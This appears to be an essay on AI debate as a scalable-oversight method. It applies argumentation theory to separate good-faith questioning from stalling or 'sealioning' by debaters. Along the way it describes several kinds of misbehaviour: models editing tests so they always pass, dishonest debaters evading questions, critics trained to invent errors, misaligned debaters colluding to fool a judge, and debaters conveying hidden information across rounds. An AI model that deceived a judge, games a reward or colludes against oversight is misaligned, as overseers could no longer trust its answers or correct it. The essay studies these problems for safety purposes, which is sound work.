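# Good-faith and bad-faith questioning in AI debate: what argumentation theory can and cannot detect

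## How AI debate works and what questions do in it

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the argument and decides who wins. Researchers hope to use these verdicts to train or check AI systems on work that no person could easily evaluate alone.

Questions make up a good part of any argument. A debater can ask one to expose a flaw in the other side's case, or to stall, use up the other side's space, or make the other side prove more than it should have to. The wording may be identical either way. People who study human argument have worried about this sort of trick since antiquity, so their work is a natural place to look for a way to tell the two uses apart.

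### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers shape AI systems largely by having a person, or a model standing in for a person, rate their outputs, and then training the systems to produce more of the kinds that rate highly. This works only as long as the rater can tell good outputs from bad. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments they ran at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist's answers will become lazy and wrong. AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit software tests to always pass and leave the actual problem unsolved, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

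Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a correct training signal for work that the supervisor cannot check unaided. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* illustrates it with a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. Someone who doesn't follow the science can't tell whether the report is right, so they can't reward the AI system that wrote it for making it better. The only helper who knows enough may be another AI system.

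### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets up debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and may be instructed, for example, to favour whoever "said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The rules don't treat questions as a separate kind of move, so a debater who asks one uses a turn, as with any other statement.

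"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever would hurt the other's case. The agents don't list every consideration about beaches and weather either, because the debate follows a single line of argument. An agent wins by refuting one of its opponent's points, even if it leaves others unanswered.

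Complexity theory gives some support to the hope that debate can help a weak judge settle hard questions. Let H be a judge that can do only quick checks, and let q be the question. A debate amounts to a formula of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). The formula is true if the first debater has an opening such that, whatever the second replies, the first has a further reply, and so on until H accepts. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Working alone, the same judge can settle only problems in P, the class that a computer can solve quickly.

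Counting primes shows how it works. Alice says how many primes there are in some huge range, and how many in each half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice then has to split that half again. A range of a million numbers shrinks to a single number in about twenty rounds, and the judge tests that number. Bob's move is in effect a question (how many here, exactly?), and the rules give Alice no way to dodge it. She can't reply that the range is unclear or ask Bob something instead, as she could in a debate in ordinary language.

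The proposal depends on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question in each setting. If it holds, two well-trained debaters should both end up telling the truth, because a lie gives the opponent an easy win. Irving and colleagues are also concerned that when only winning or losing counts, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. The gamble might be a subtle argument that could turn out to matter, or an attempt to mislead.

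### Training, answering and the two sides' roles

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train AI systems. Agents play many debates, and the verdicts serve as rewards that reinforce winning behaviour. After training, the system can state its answer without running a debate. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the aim as training models towards an equilibrium in which the best strategy for both debaters is to answer honestly.

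Other work uses debate only at the moment when someone wants an answer, and no model learns from the result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this kind with 507 people, on claims about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer brought no gain. Weaker AI models in the judge's seat got no comparable benefit in most settings, and sometimes did worse after the debate than before it. (Some researchers also say "debate" when several models discuss a problem and then vote. That procedure has no judge to persuade, and it is a different subject.)

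A stalling question that works at answer time spoils one verdict, but one that works in training earns a reward, which teaches the system to ask more questions like it.

Roles also differ between debate designs. In the original game, both agents offer an answer and both attack. Many newer designs have a proposer, which offers an answer, and a critic, which responds to it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, without any training, a version in which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained its debaters and split a fixed reward between them. If six of eight judge votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. This critic does better whenever the judge rejects the answer, whether or not the answer is right. It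 also has no answer of its own to defend, so it can ask many questions at little risk.

### What a question can do

A question in a debate can serve at least five purposes.

- It can clear up a term. One of the OpenAI debates concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, and the phrase "the displacement of the iceberg" could cover the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The dishonest side's argument needed one reading for its first step and the other for its second. Asking which one it had in mind is the obvious reply.
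- It can pin the opponent to a statement. In a toy example from the same work, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), and backs this up by saying that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks for that range in symbols. If the range starts above 5, it contains only the prime 7 and the claim is false. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but 5 now belongs to both halves of the count and the total no longer follows.
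- It can challenge a premise. "Will the passport arrive in time?" would have done the same work in the holiday debate as Alice's flat statement. It takes one line to ask, and the answer may take several.
- It can direct the judge's attention, either towards the weak step in an argument or away from it.
- It can use up time. A debater who fills a turn with a question has asserted nothing that the other side can attack.

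A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how much it helps to make a debater commit to a single claim. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge program that saw nothing else. With four pixels in all, the honest side won 59.7% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. When the liar had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it, the honest side won 85.2% of the time. The game's rules secured this commitment without any questions, but in a debate conducted in words, a debater usually has to secure it by asking.

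### The physics debates of 2019

Barnes and colleagues tried the game with people in all the roles because the language models of the time weren't capable enough. They took most of their problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding but very little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, while the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a worse answer. Nobody has to lie in the original proposal, but requiring one debater to do so makes the test sharper, because if an honest debater can beat every liar, a debater who only wants to win should choose honesty.

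The researchers aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They chose this demanding target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge would not have shown.

In the first format, debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Early judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tended to rush. The team then brought in better judges, who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so the team concluded that this procedure would not reach the target and moved on to more structured ones. They based this conclusion largely on watching debates go wrong, because they had set aside statistical comparisons to run trials faster. Their observations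 therefore show how free-text debates fail but don't measure how often they do.

Questions play a large part in how debates fail. The honest debater needs to draw the judge's attention to the one false step in the opposing argument. In practice, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, claim it was too vague to answer, or pretend to misunderstand it. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. Both sides drifted into repeating the most appealing part of their own case, and the dishonest side often steered the conversation.

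Free-text debate can still improve judges' accuracy, as it did in the human debates about short stories described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debaters could quote passages, and the judge could join in. Earlier experiments with one or two turns on the same set of questions had found no significant benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the researchers attributed the difference to longer debates, a judge who could not see the story, and the judge's freedom to question the debaters. It's unclear how much the judge's questions contributed. Elasky and colleagues let an AI judge ask questions in preliminary trials with one model and found no significant effect on accuracy. The quotations may matter more, because a passage from the story gives the judge something to hold an evasive debater to, which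 an argument about buoyancy usually doesn't.

### A question about ice

Barnes and colleagues reproduce an exchange that shows the problem. Just after the two debaters agree on a point, the honest one asks the other to imagine that the ice freezes unevenly, so that its density varies from place to place. The honest debater then asks whether the water level still stays the same after melting, however the density varies. A yes or no would be enough, and the honest debater could build on either answer.

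The dishonest debater gives neither, and instead asks "What do you mean by the density varying?" and whether the overall density, total mass over total volume, stays constant. The dishonest debater then asks why the honest debater gives the same answer for two cases when their densities differ. The message runs to about 240 characters, most of a turn under the original limit, and contains no claim about what the water does.

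The researchers believed this debater did not want to answer, pretended to be confused to gain time, and added a question to take control of the debate. They ran the experiment, so they were in a good position to know. But the debater's words can also be read without the label "dishonest".

"The density varies" has two readings. The ice might be packed more tightly in some places than in others, with the average unchanged, or the average itself might change. The difference is irrelevant because a floating body displaces its own weight of water either way. A debater who hasn't worked that out yet has a good reason to ask, and so does one who has and wants the judge to see it. The second question is even better because it asks why density makes no difference, which is what a puzzled judge most needs to hear. If the roles were reversed and a bluffing opponent kept repeating "the same, regardless"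 without explaining why, an honest debater should send roughly this message.

A judge also can't simply penalise requests for clarification. Barnes and colleagues list them among the tools an honest debater already has against an opponent who shifts between meanings, so a penalty would hurt the debater it was meant to protect. They found a similar problem with vague language. A judge can't rule that whoever speaks ambiguously loses, because the honest debater will inevitably be ambiguous too. They later tried cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. They also encountered obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find.

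If the message alone doesn't show whether the debater asked in good faith, we can only look at the conduct around it. The dishonest debater asked for clarification and changed the subject in the same turn, without waiting to hear what the question meant. That is a little suspicious, but honest people often do it too.

### Argumentation theory, commitment and burden of proof

Argumentation theory is the study of how people exchange reasons when they disagree, and which moves in that exchange are reasonable. Philosophers, linguists and communication scholars have developed it since the 1950s, partly because formal logic was designed around mathematical proof and was of little use for everyday argument. The ice exchange is an example of a problem familiar in the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains that most fallacies have a "reasonable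 counterpart", which makes it difficult to tell on a given occasion whether an argument is the fallacy or the legitimate version. An attack on a witness's character, for example, is fair when the argument depends on the witness's word. The same entry reports a suggestion that some fallacies may be aimed not at the opponent but at a third party, who is fooled because they don't know the details. In AI debate, that third party is the judge.

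In argumentation theory, a commitment is a statement that a party has put on record in a dialogue and must defend or withdraw, whether or not the party believes it. The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim when challenged or withdraw it. *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue* (Rhode, 2017) separates commitments from beliefs on the grounds that neither implies the other. For example, people can deny something aloud while privately wondering whether it is true. This distinction is useful in AI debate because a judge can identify a commitment from the transcript without deciding what a model believes, or whether it believes anything.

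On the strictest version of the burden of proof that Rhode discusses, a debater must support any assertion as soon as someone questions it, and the questioner doesn't have to give a reason for doubting it. By this rule, the dishonest debater in the ice exchange took on no burden and gave the honest one a new claim to defend.

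## What good and bad faith mean when both sides want to win

The debater who responded to a question about ice with two more questions seems to be arguing in bad faith, but it's hard to say exactly what that means. In everyday use, people argue in good faith if they are open to changing their minds. Claeys (2024), in *Just Asking! On "Friendly" Forms of Harassment*, quotes Emily Sullivan and colleagues, who define good faith roughly as a willingness to change one's views in response to some conceivable evidence or argument from the other side.

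The reward in AI debate is zero-sum, so a debater who comes round to the opponent's view loses. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction. The critic often conceded early in training and rarely did so by the end. By the everyday standard of good faith, both sides of a well-trained debate are in bad faith from the start, including the side that is right. A useful definition has to separate good-faith questions from bad-faith ones when both sides are trying to win.

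One could judge whether a question is in good faith by the questioner's sincerity (whether it lacks the answer and is seeking it), by the questioner's motive (whether it is trying to wear down or discredit the other side), or by the question's function (how it affects the verdict).

### Sincerity

In his 1969 account of speech acts, the philosopher John Searle held that people who ask an ordinary question don't know the answer, want to know it, and are trying to get it from the hearer. Teachers are an exception, because they ask pupils questions whose answers the teachers already know. Searle said that an examiner wants to find out whether the pupil knows the answer. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, treats exam questions as a distinct speech act in which the asker has access to the answer.

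*On asking* (Flamini, 2026) widens the condition further, using a survey by the philosopher Lani Watson. Watson described short scenes, each to about 5,000 people, and asked whether they contained a question. In one scene, a teacher lays out ten pencils, takes two away and asks a pupil how many are left. Of the people asked, 84% said this was a question. In another, a woman at a staff meeting asks a rude colleague what he thought of a suggestion from the week before. She knows he hasn't read the minutes and wants to expose him. Here 62% saw a question and 29% didn't. Only 35% saw one when somebody looked out at the rain and asked whether it would ever stop.

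Flamini concludes that an utterance is a real question only if it aims to get an answer. The question is sincere if the questioner wants that answer either to settle their own curiosity or to make an audience start wondering. So the woman at the staff meeting is sincere, because she wants her other colleagues to wonder.

This wider condition fits AI debate much better than Searle's original, because debaters ask questions largely for the judge's benefit. But it is too permissive. The dishonest debater in the ice exchange meets it, because he asked why two cases with different densities got the same answer and would have been glad if the judge had started wondering too. A staller who wants an answer only because it will use up the opponent's space fails the condition, but can ask the question in exactly the same words as a debater who meets it.

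Sincerity might still have some observable effect on a debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports such an effect in debates on subjective questions with no verifiable answer. That finding concerns the positions models defend, and it's unclear whether anything similar holds for the questions they ask.

### The equal-knowledge argument

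There is a more general argument against using sincerity as the test:

1. A sincere request for information requires that the asker lacks the answer.
2. A debater that can predict the answer doesn't lack it.
3. Debaters that are copies of one model can largely predict each other's answers.
4. So nearly every question between them is insincere, including the honest debater's questions.

If this is right, a judge who punished insincere questions would punish both sides about equally.

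The third premise comes from the theory of cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues rely on the idea that copies of one model "know everything the other knows". The honest debater therefore knows in advance how the dishonest one would answer a question or, if the answers would vary, how often each would come up. It still asks, because it needs an answer it can show the judge.

Barnes and colleagues tried to reproduce this in rules for human debaters, who aren't copies of each other. If an answer in cross-examination surprises the questioner, the players go back to the round the question was about, settle the answer, and replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without a restart, both players could predict every answer they wanted to use. So in this design, asking a question without knowing the answer is a fault to repair.

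Models choose their words partly at random, so a questioner who knows that a copy will say "only the ice" 60% of the time still can't be sure what it will say next. This makes little difference in cross-examination, where the questioner may ask around ten times and pick which answer to show. With a 60/40 split, ten independent tries produce each answer at least once more than 99% of the time.

Debaters sometimes ask questions whose answers they can't predict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a protocol from earlier theoretical work in which the proposer estimates the probability that the next step of a computation comes out as 1. Each debater then asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers, drops the whole part, and counts the step as a 1 if the result is no higher than the proposer's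 estimate. Neither debater knows what number it will get, and both need one, so Searle's conditions hold. The questions are sincere, but this has nothing to do with good faith, because the exchange is basically a coin toss set up so that neither side can choose the outcome.

A better objection is that debaters reason privately. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, each debater reasons in a hidden section before writing anything the opponent or judge can see. If the proposer's visible solution jumps from one equation to another without explanation, the critic may not know how the proposer got there, even though the same model wrote both sides. The critic could probably guess, since it would likely have reasoned similarly, but the guess may be wrong. How well one copy can predict another after both have reasoned privately is an empirical question. Barnes and colleagues assume perfect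 prediction in their theoretical argument and don't measure it.

The debaters may also have unequal information. One may have spent hours running an experiment while the other has only read the summary, or they may be different models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that the choice of models matters separately from how they interact. Its own experiment keeps the procedure fixed and varies the group, from three copies of one model to models from different families, to see how similarity affects the disagreements the models express. These are discussions among peers, with no judge to persuade, but the earlier results are a reason to be careful about extending the argument from copies to mixed pairs.

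I think these objections show that premise 3 is too strong as a general claim. They don't show that sincerity works as a test, because they establish only that some questions between debaters are sincere, and those may not be the good ones. An honest debater who knows exactly where the flaw is will ask the most useful questions, even though they are the least sincere.

### Motive and the sea lion

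"Sealioning" is internet slang for making persistent, polite requests for evidence or explanation with a hostile purpose and a pretence of sincerity. The word comes from a 2014 comic by David Malki, in which a woman says she could do without sea lions. A sea lion appears, politely asks for evidence, and follows her home, where it keeps asking while she tries to eat breakfast and sleep. The word became associated with Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry that began the same year. Some harassers sent threats, and others swarmed their targets with innocent-sounding questions. A related charge is that somebody is "just asking questions", which means hinting at a claim without taking responsibility for it.

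According to Claeys, a target who answers uses up her time and energy and may eventually contradict herself or lose her temper. If she refuses, she looks as if she has no answer. The sea lion can therefore succeed either by keeping her from doing anything else or by undermining her authority, usually in front of onlookers. An AI debater with room to answer only three of ten questions is in much the same position, with the judge as the onlooker, although models don't lose patience the way people do.

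Many definitions of sealioning require malice, but Claeys's does not. She starts from a definition of harassment by the legal scholar Anita Bernstein, which covers conduct with the "purpose or effect" of creating a hostile environment. Her main example is a 2020 Belgian television interview with the actress and playwright Sachli Gholamalizad. The host repeatedly asked whether her experiences of racism were real, though she had explained them and was visibly tired of the subject. He was friendly and seemed eager to learn, so Claeys calls him a good-willed sea lion, in contrast to the ill-willed ones of Gamergate. She still holds him responsible because he could reasonably have been expected to know better. She calls this culpable ignorance.

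She contrasts him with a feminist who writes to a game developer out of real concern about unethical practices in the industry. These questions also take up the developer's time, but the questioner cares about the truth and the exchange may improve the developer's work. In practice, the two differ in how they respond to an answer. If the host had asked once, listened and moved on, Claeys would not have called it harassment.

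Weirich (2023), in *On "Just Asking Questions"*, defines asking in bad faith as asking without being willing to accept the answer, with the purpose of obscuring the truth, or without a desire to learn. By that definition, a Socratic debater who already knows the answer again counts as asking in bad faith, because it has nothing to learn. But Weirich also points out that questions can mislead whatever the asker's motive, by presupposing something false or making a settled matter look open. For example, a judge who reads "Why did you drop the minus sign in line four?" may assume that there was a minus sign to drop.

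Motive is a poor test for trained debaters for much the same reason as sincerity. Both debaters are rewarded for winning, so every question they ask has that same purpose. A question may also have a narrower aim, such as exposing a flaw or using up the opponent's space, and a developer might find that aim written out in the private reasoning. But training can reinforce stalling questions because they have won debates, even if the model never writes down a plan to stall.

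Culpable ignorance doesn't transfer well to AI debate either, because it depends on what a debater should have known before it asked. A debater that is a copy of its opponent should have known nearly everything the opponent knows, so nearly every question it asked would be culpable.

### The complaint about "sealioning"

The journalist Jesse Singal argues in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right* that "sealioning" is an accusation of bad faith, which is usually hard to prove because nobody can see inside another person's head. In Singal's experience, people who make controversial claims in public constantly use the term to dismiss polite challengers and avoid defending their opinions. In such cases, the accuser is often the one acting in bad faith.

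Singal also defends the sea lion in the comic, since the woman has just said that she could do without its entire species. Malki had already replied to that reading in a 2015 note, which said that the sea lion stands for people who behave in a certain way, and that objecting to them isn't like prejudice against a species because behaviour is a choice. Singal finds this unconvincing because it matters what kind of statement is being questioned. Asking somebody to justify contempt for a whole group isn't silly in the way that badgering them about a superhero film is. Singal still accepts that people may block questioners who become too aggressive.

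Defenders of the term have two main replies. Claeys argues that naming the behaviour helps targets recognise it and lets onlookers step in. She also thinks the behaviour is observable, because a sea lion receives clear information, refuses to acknowledge it, and asks the same thing again in slightly different words. Weirich argues that we can assess a question's presuppositions and consequences regardless of the intent behind it.

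I find these replies fairly persuasive, but only because they mostly don't depend on motive. If a question is faulty because it is repetitive or has false presuppositions, we don't need to know why it was asked. The replies also leave part of Singal's complaint unanswered, since an evasive answerer can always insist that the question has already been clearly answered. Onlookers can reject this claim if they understand the subject, as viewers of a television interview often do. The judge in an AI debate often doesn't understand it, which is why the debate is held. A dishonest proposer with no answer to a good question could accuse the critic of sealioning, and a judge who took such accusations seriously would be rewarding the evasion.

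### Function

The remaining option is to judge questioning by its effect on the verdict rather than by the questioner's intentions. Under the working definition here, questioning is in bad faith if it improves the questioner's chance of winning through something other than what the answers show, such as delay, using up the available space or shifting the burden of proof. This definition was made for AI debate and doesn't come from the literature on sealioning.

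We can make this more precise by comparing three probabilities that the questioner wins:

- *p₀*, if it doesn't ask the questions
- *p₁*, if it asks them under the normal limits on time and space
- *p₂*, if it asks them and the judge receives full, truthful answers that cost nobody any time or space

The total gain from asking is *p₁ − p₀*. Of this, *p₂ − p₀* comes from what the answers show. The remaining *p₁ − p₂* is the bad-faith part, which comes from something else, such as exhausted space. If *p₀* is 50%, *p₁* is 65% and *p₂* is 55%, questioning raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points, of which 5 come from the answers and 10 are the bad-faith part.

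"What the answers show" has to include what truthful answers *would* show. In the holiday debate, "Will the passport arrive in time?" might persuade the judge before Bob answers. That's fine, because a truthful answer would reveal the same problem. But if no minus sign is missing, the truthful answer to the question about the minus sign is "I didn't drop one", so any advantage from asking it comes from the false suggestion.

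This comparison is much easier to run on AI debates than on human ones, because a developer can restart an AI debate from the same point many times, with the questions removed or with extra room for answers. The difficulty is *p₂*, which requires somebody to supply full and truthful answers. An expert can write them for a physics puzzle with a known solution, but no person may be able to write them for the problems that debate is ultimately meant to handle. So the definition is useful for testing a debate format on problems with known solutions, but much less useful for ruling on a particular question during a real debate.

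*Fighting falsity* (Aird, 2025) offers another standard that doesn't depend on the questioner's good intentions. Aird argues that a good objection is "apt", a term from virtue epistemology for a performance that succeeds because of the performer's competence. The two standards differ when a question succeeds by luck. A debater who asks about a random line and happens to hit the error hasn't asked aptly, but the question still serves its function because the judge learns about a real error.

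Under this definition, a sincere person can be accused of bad faith because the opponent ran out of space, which sounds odd. The definition also misses cases where the judge gives an answer too much weight. A critic might ask about a trivial slip, get a full and truthful answer, and win because the judge thinks any slip is fatal. The question counts as good faith because the advantage comes from what the answer shows, even though the verdict is wrong.

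### Four questioners

Four hypothetical critics illustrate the differences. A Socratic critic knows where the proposer's count of primes goes wrong and asks for the list so that the judge will see the error. A hostile critic wants only to make the proposer look foolish, but asks about a step that is wrong. A confused critic sincerely asks for one definition after another until the proposer has no room left to defend its main step. A staller asks what a word means when it already knows.

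| Questioner | Sincerity | Motive | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | Bad faith on Searle's ordinary condition, good if making the judge wonder is enough | Good faith | Good faith |
| Hostile, finds a real flaw | Depends on whether it already knows the answer | Bad faith | Good faith |
| Confused, exhausts the answerer | Good faith | Good faith, unless it should have known better | Bad faith if it gains from the lost space |
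| Staller | Bad faith | Bad faith | Bad faith if the stalling helps it |

The hostile critic is the most important case for AI debate, because the method depends on someone having a strong incentive to find what is wrong with an answer. It makes no sense to penalise a critic for wanting to discredit the proposer, since a question that reveals a real flaw helps the judge whatever the critic's motive.

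The confused critic is a harder case. The judge reaches the same wrong verdict whether the critic was confused or cunning, and if the debate is part of training, the reward reinforces the questions either way. This is the main reason to define bad faith by function in AI debate, even though that definition is a worse account of what people ordinarily mean by the term. Most people would rightly forgive a confused student who asked too many questions.

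It also means we no longer need to know whether the dishonest debater in the ice exchange was really confused about density. The questions were in bad faith if a complete explanation, with no limit on space, would have shown the judge that the variation in density was irrelevant, and the debater gained because the honest side had no room to give it. They were fair if that explanation would have exposed a gap in the honest side's case.

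### A critic that may lie

Some researchers think the critic's good faith doesn't matter. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that when they deploy a model, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and any later turns. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would therefore consider the debate to be working correctly even if the critic lied, as long as the proposer's first answer ended up correct and aligned.

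The reasoning is that a proposer who expects the strongest possible attack has to write an answer that survives it. A correct and clearly explained answer should survive more often than a flawed one, so training favours it. The results offer some support, as the proposer's accuracy still improved against a critic that invented errors. The lawyer comparison is a bit generous, though, since even lawyers who defend guilty clients aren't supposed to lie to the court.

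For this position to be right, at least four things have to be true.

Real flaws must still count for more than invented ones. Let *a* be the proposer's chance of winning when its answer is correct, and *b* its chance when the answer is wrong. The verdicts favour correct answers only if *a* is greater than *b*. A lying critic could reduce *a* from 90% to 60% and *b* from 50% to 20%, but the gap would still be 40 points, so the proposer would gain as much from being right as before. If the critic wins almost every time, however, both chances approach zero, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Something like this happened in preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's output, where the critic came to dominate and accuracy collapsed.

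**The lying must stay in the critic's role.** This condition seems to me the most doubtful. Kenton and colleagues train one model to play both parts, so rewarding it for inventing a quotation as the critic changes the same weights that later produce the proposer's answers. Discarding the critic's text doesn't undo that change. Their case for debate rests on a similar worry, that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with tests may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. It remains an open question whether a model can learn to deceive in one role without becoming more deceptive in the other. Using separate models would remove the most direct way for deception to spread between the roles, but would double the memory needed.

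Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers expect to avoid this by starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude.

**Nobody can rely on the rest of the debate.** A person who reads a debate to decide what to believe also takes in the critic's lies, so a transcript can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues show that a debater often has many ways to win and can choose among them to convey information about an unrelated hypothesis. In their model, the bias in each round can be too small to affect the verdict, while the total information conveyed grows in proportion to the number of cross-examination rounds. This matters little if the judge is a frozen model and the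 developer deletes the transcripts, but much more if people read them or a developer uses them to train another system.

The argument is also more convincing for false statements than for questions. In the simplest version of the Google DeepMind setup, the judge decides after the critic speaks once, so the proposer never has to use its space answering a question. In a longer debate, a proposer with a correct answer may lose because it used its limited space on definitions, which lowers *a* even though the critic never lied.

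## Types of dialogue and shifts between them

Argumentation theorists sort conversations by purpose, and explain many unfair moves as moves that belong in a different kind of conversation from the one the parties are supposed to be having. On this view, a stalling question looks like a request for information but is really a move in a fight. This approach seems to need only the transcript, which matters because a judge in the middle of a debate can't rerun it without the questions to see whether they changed the verdict.

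### The six types

In 1995, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published a list of six types of dialogue, distinguished by their starting situation, the goal the parties share, and what each party wants for itself. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the list, which is roughly as follows.

| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Each party's aim |
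|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by argument | Persuade the other party |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Reach agreed knowledge | Find a proof, or destroy one |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the most for oneself |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Spread knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
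| Deliberation | A need to act | Reach a decision | Influence the decision |
| Eristic | Conflict and antagonism | Reach a provisional accommodation | Strike at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

Eristic dialogue takes its name from the Greek word for strife. Quarrels are the familiar example, but the type also includes verbal sparring to show who is cleverer.

The shared goal of a dialogue can differ from the participants' individual aims. Krabbe (2001) points out in *Meeting in the House of Callias* that the goal of a persuasion dialogue is to resolve a dispute, but each party aims to convince the other. In a negotiation, both sides want a deal, but each wants the better terms. So people can compete hard without being in an eristic dialogue. Aristotle distinguishes eristic arguers by their desire to win at all costs and their willingness to use any argument that works.

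In the later *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton calls the types normative models because each describes how a conversation of that kind ought to go. Real conversations don't have to match any type exactly. He also adds a seventh type, discovery dialogue, in which the parties don't know at the start what claim they will end up testing. This type matters little for AI debate, which usually starts from a stated answer.

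The type of dialogue affects which questions are allowed. Suppose both parties have accepted the second step of an argument, and one then asks, "Are you sure about step two?" This is generally allowed in a persuasion dialogue, where the parties may withdraw what they said earlier. It is not allowed in the strictest form of inquiry, where the parties cannot withdraw a statement once they have accepted it.

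### Examination and interrogation

Two further kinds of dialogue matter here because one party asks nearly all the questions.

In an examination, the questioner tests whether the answerer knows what they claim to know. Aristotle thought that people without knowledge of a subject could do this to a supposed expert. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, describe how the layman gets the would-be expert to commit to various statements, then uses those statements to refute the would-be expert. They also mention that a skilled questioner can abuse this method to confuse a genuine expert and appear to be the greater expert.

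Theorists disagree about how to classify examination dialogue. Walton and Krabbe originally counted it as a kind of inquiry. Krabbe and van Laar think it depends on the examinee. A job candidate who insists on being right for the post is defending a position, so the interview is a persuasion dialogue, but if the candidate is as unsure as the interviewer, it is an inquiry. Walton later treats examination as mainly information-seeking, with a second aim of checking the information's reliability, for example by comparing an answer with earlier ones. *Discovering Inconsistency Through Examination Dialogues* (Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon, 2005) makes it a separate type and models it as a dialogue that the questioner wins by exposing an inconsistency in the answers.

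How we judge a question meant as a trap depends on the purpose of examination. Such a question looks like an abuse if the purpose is to gather information, but it is skilled examination if the purpose is to expose contradictions.

Walton (2003), in *The interrogation as a type of dialogue*, classes interrogation as a subtype of information-seeking dialogue with its own goals, rules and techniques. A tourist who asks a shopkeeper the way to the station expects help, whereas an interrogator often faces someone who would rather not answer. Walton asks whether interrogation is just a degenerate form of rational discussion, or whether arguments in a well-conducted interrogation can be correct given its proper aims. AI debate can also require getting clear answers from an unwilling respondent, since a dishonest debater has every reason to avoid giving them.

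### What makes a shift fair

A shift is a move from one type of dialogue to another. Many shifts are harmless. In an example from Walton and Macagno, a homeowner and a contractor are negotiating over a house. The contractor has agreed to steel girders for the roof and wants the homeowner to accept shallow foundations in return. The homeowner stops bargaining and asks whether the government has standards for this kind of soil, and how deep the foundations of nearby buildings are. This shift from negotiation to information-seeking improves the discussion, because a sensible owner wouldn't bargain away foundations the house needs to stand.

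A shift from one type of dialogue to another is licit if the second dialogue takes place within the first and advances it, which theorists call an embedding. A shift is also licit if the parties agree to do something else, as when negotiators finish for the day and go to a bar to argue about soccer.

An illicit shift is a concealed or one-sided move to another type of dialogue that serves one party's ends at the expense of the shared goal. In Walton's example of a damaging shift, union and management start attacking each other bitterly during a wage negotiation, which may block a deal. Krabbe and van Laar add that one party can force a discussion to become eristic when the other entered it for different reasons.

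Sometimes the shift consists of a single question. In another of Walton and Macagno's examples, a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he replies, "Why should I?" The question would suit a persuasion dialogue in which she had claimed that he ought to wash them. But she has offered a deal, so he should accept it, refuse it or propose another. Walton and Macagno conclude that he isn't interested in a deal and wants her to lose.

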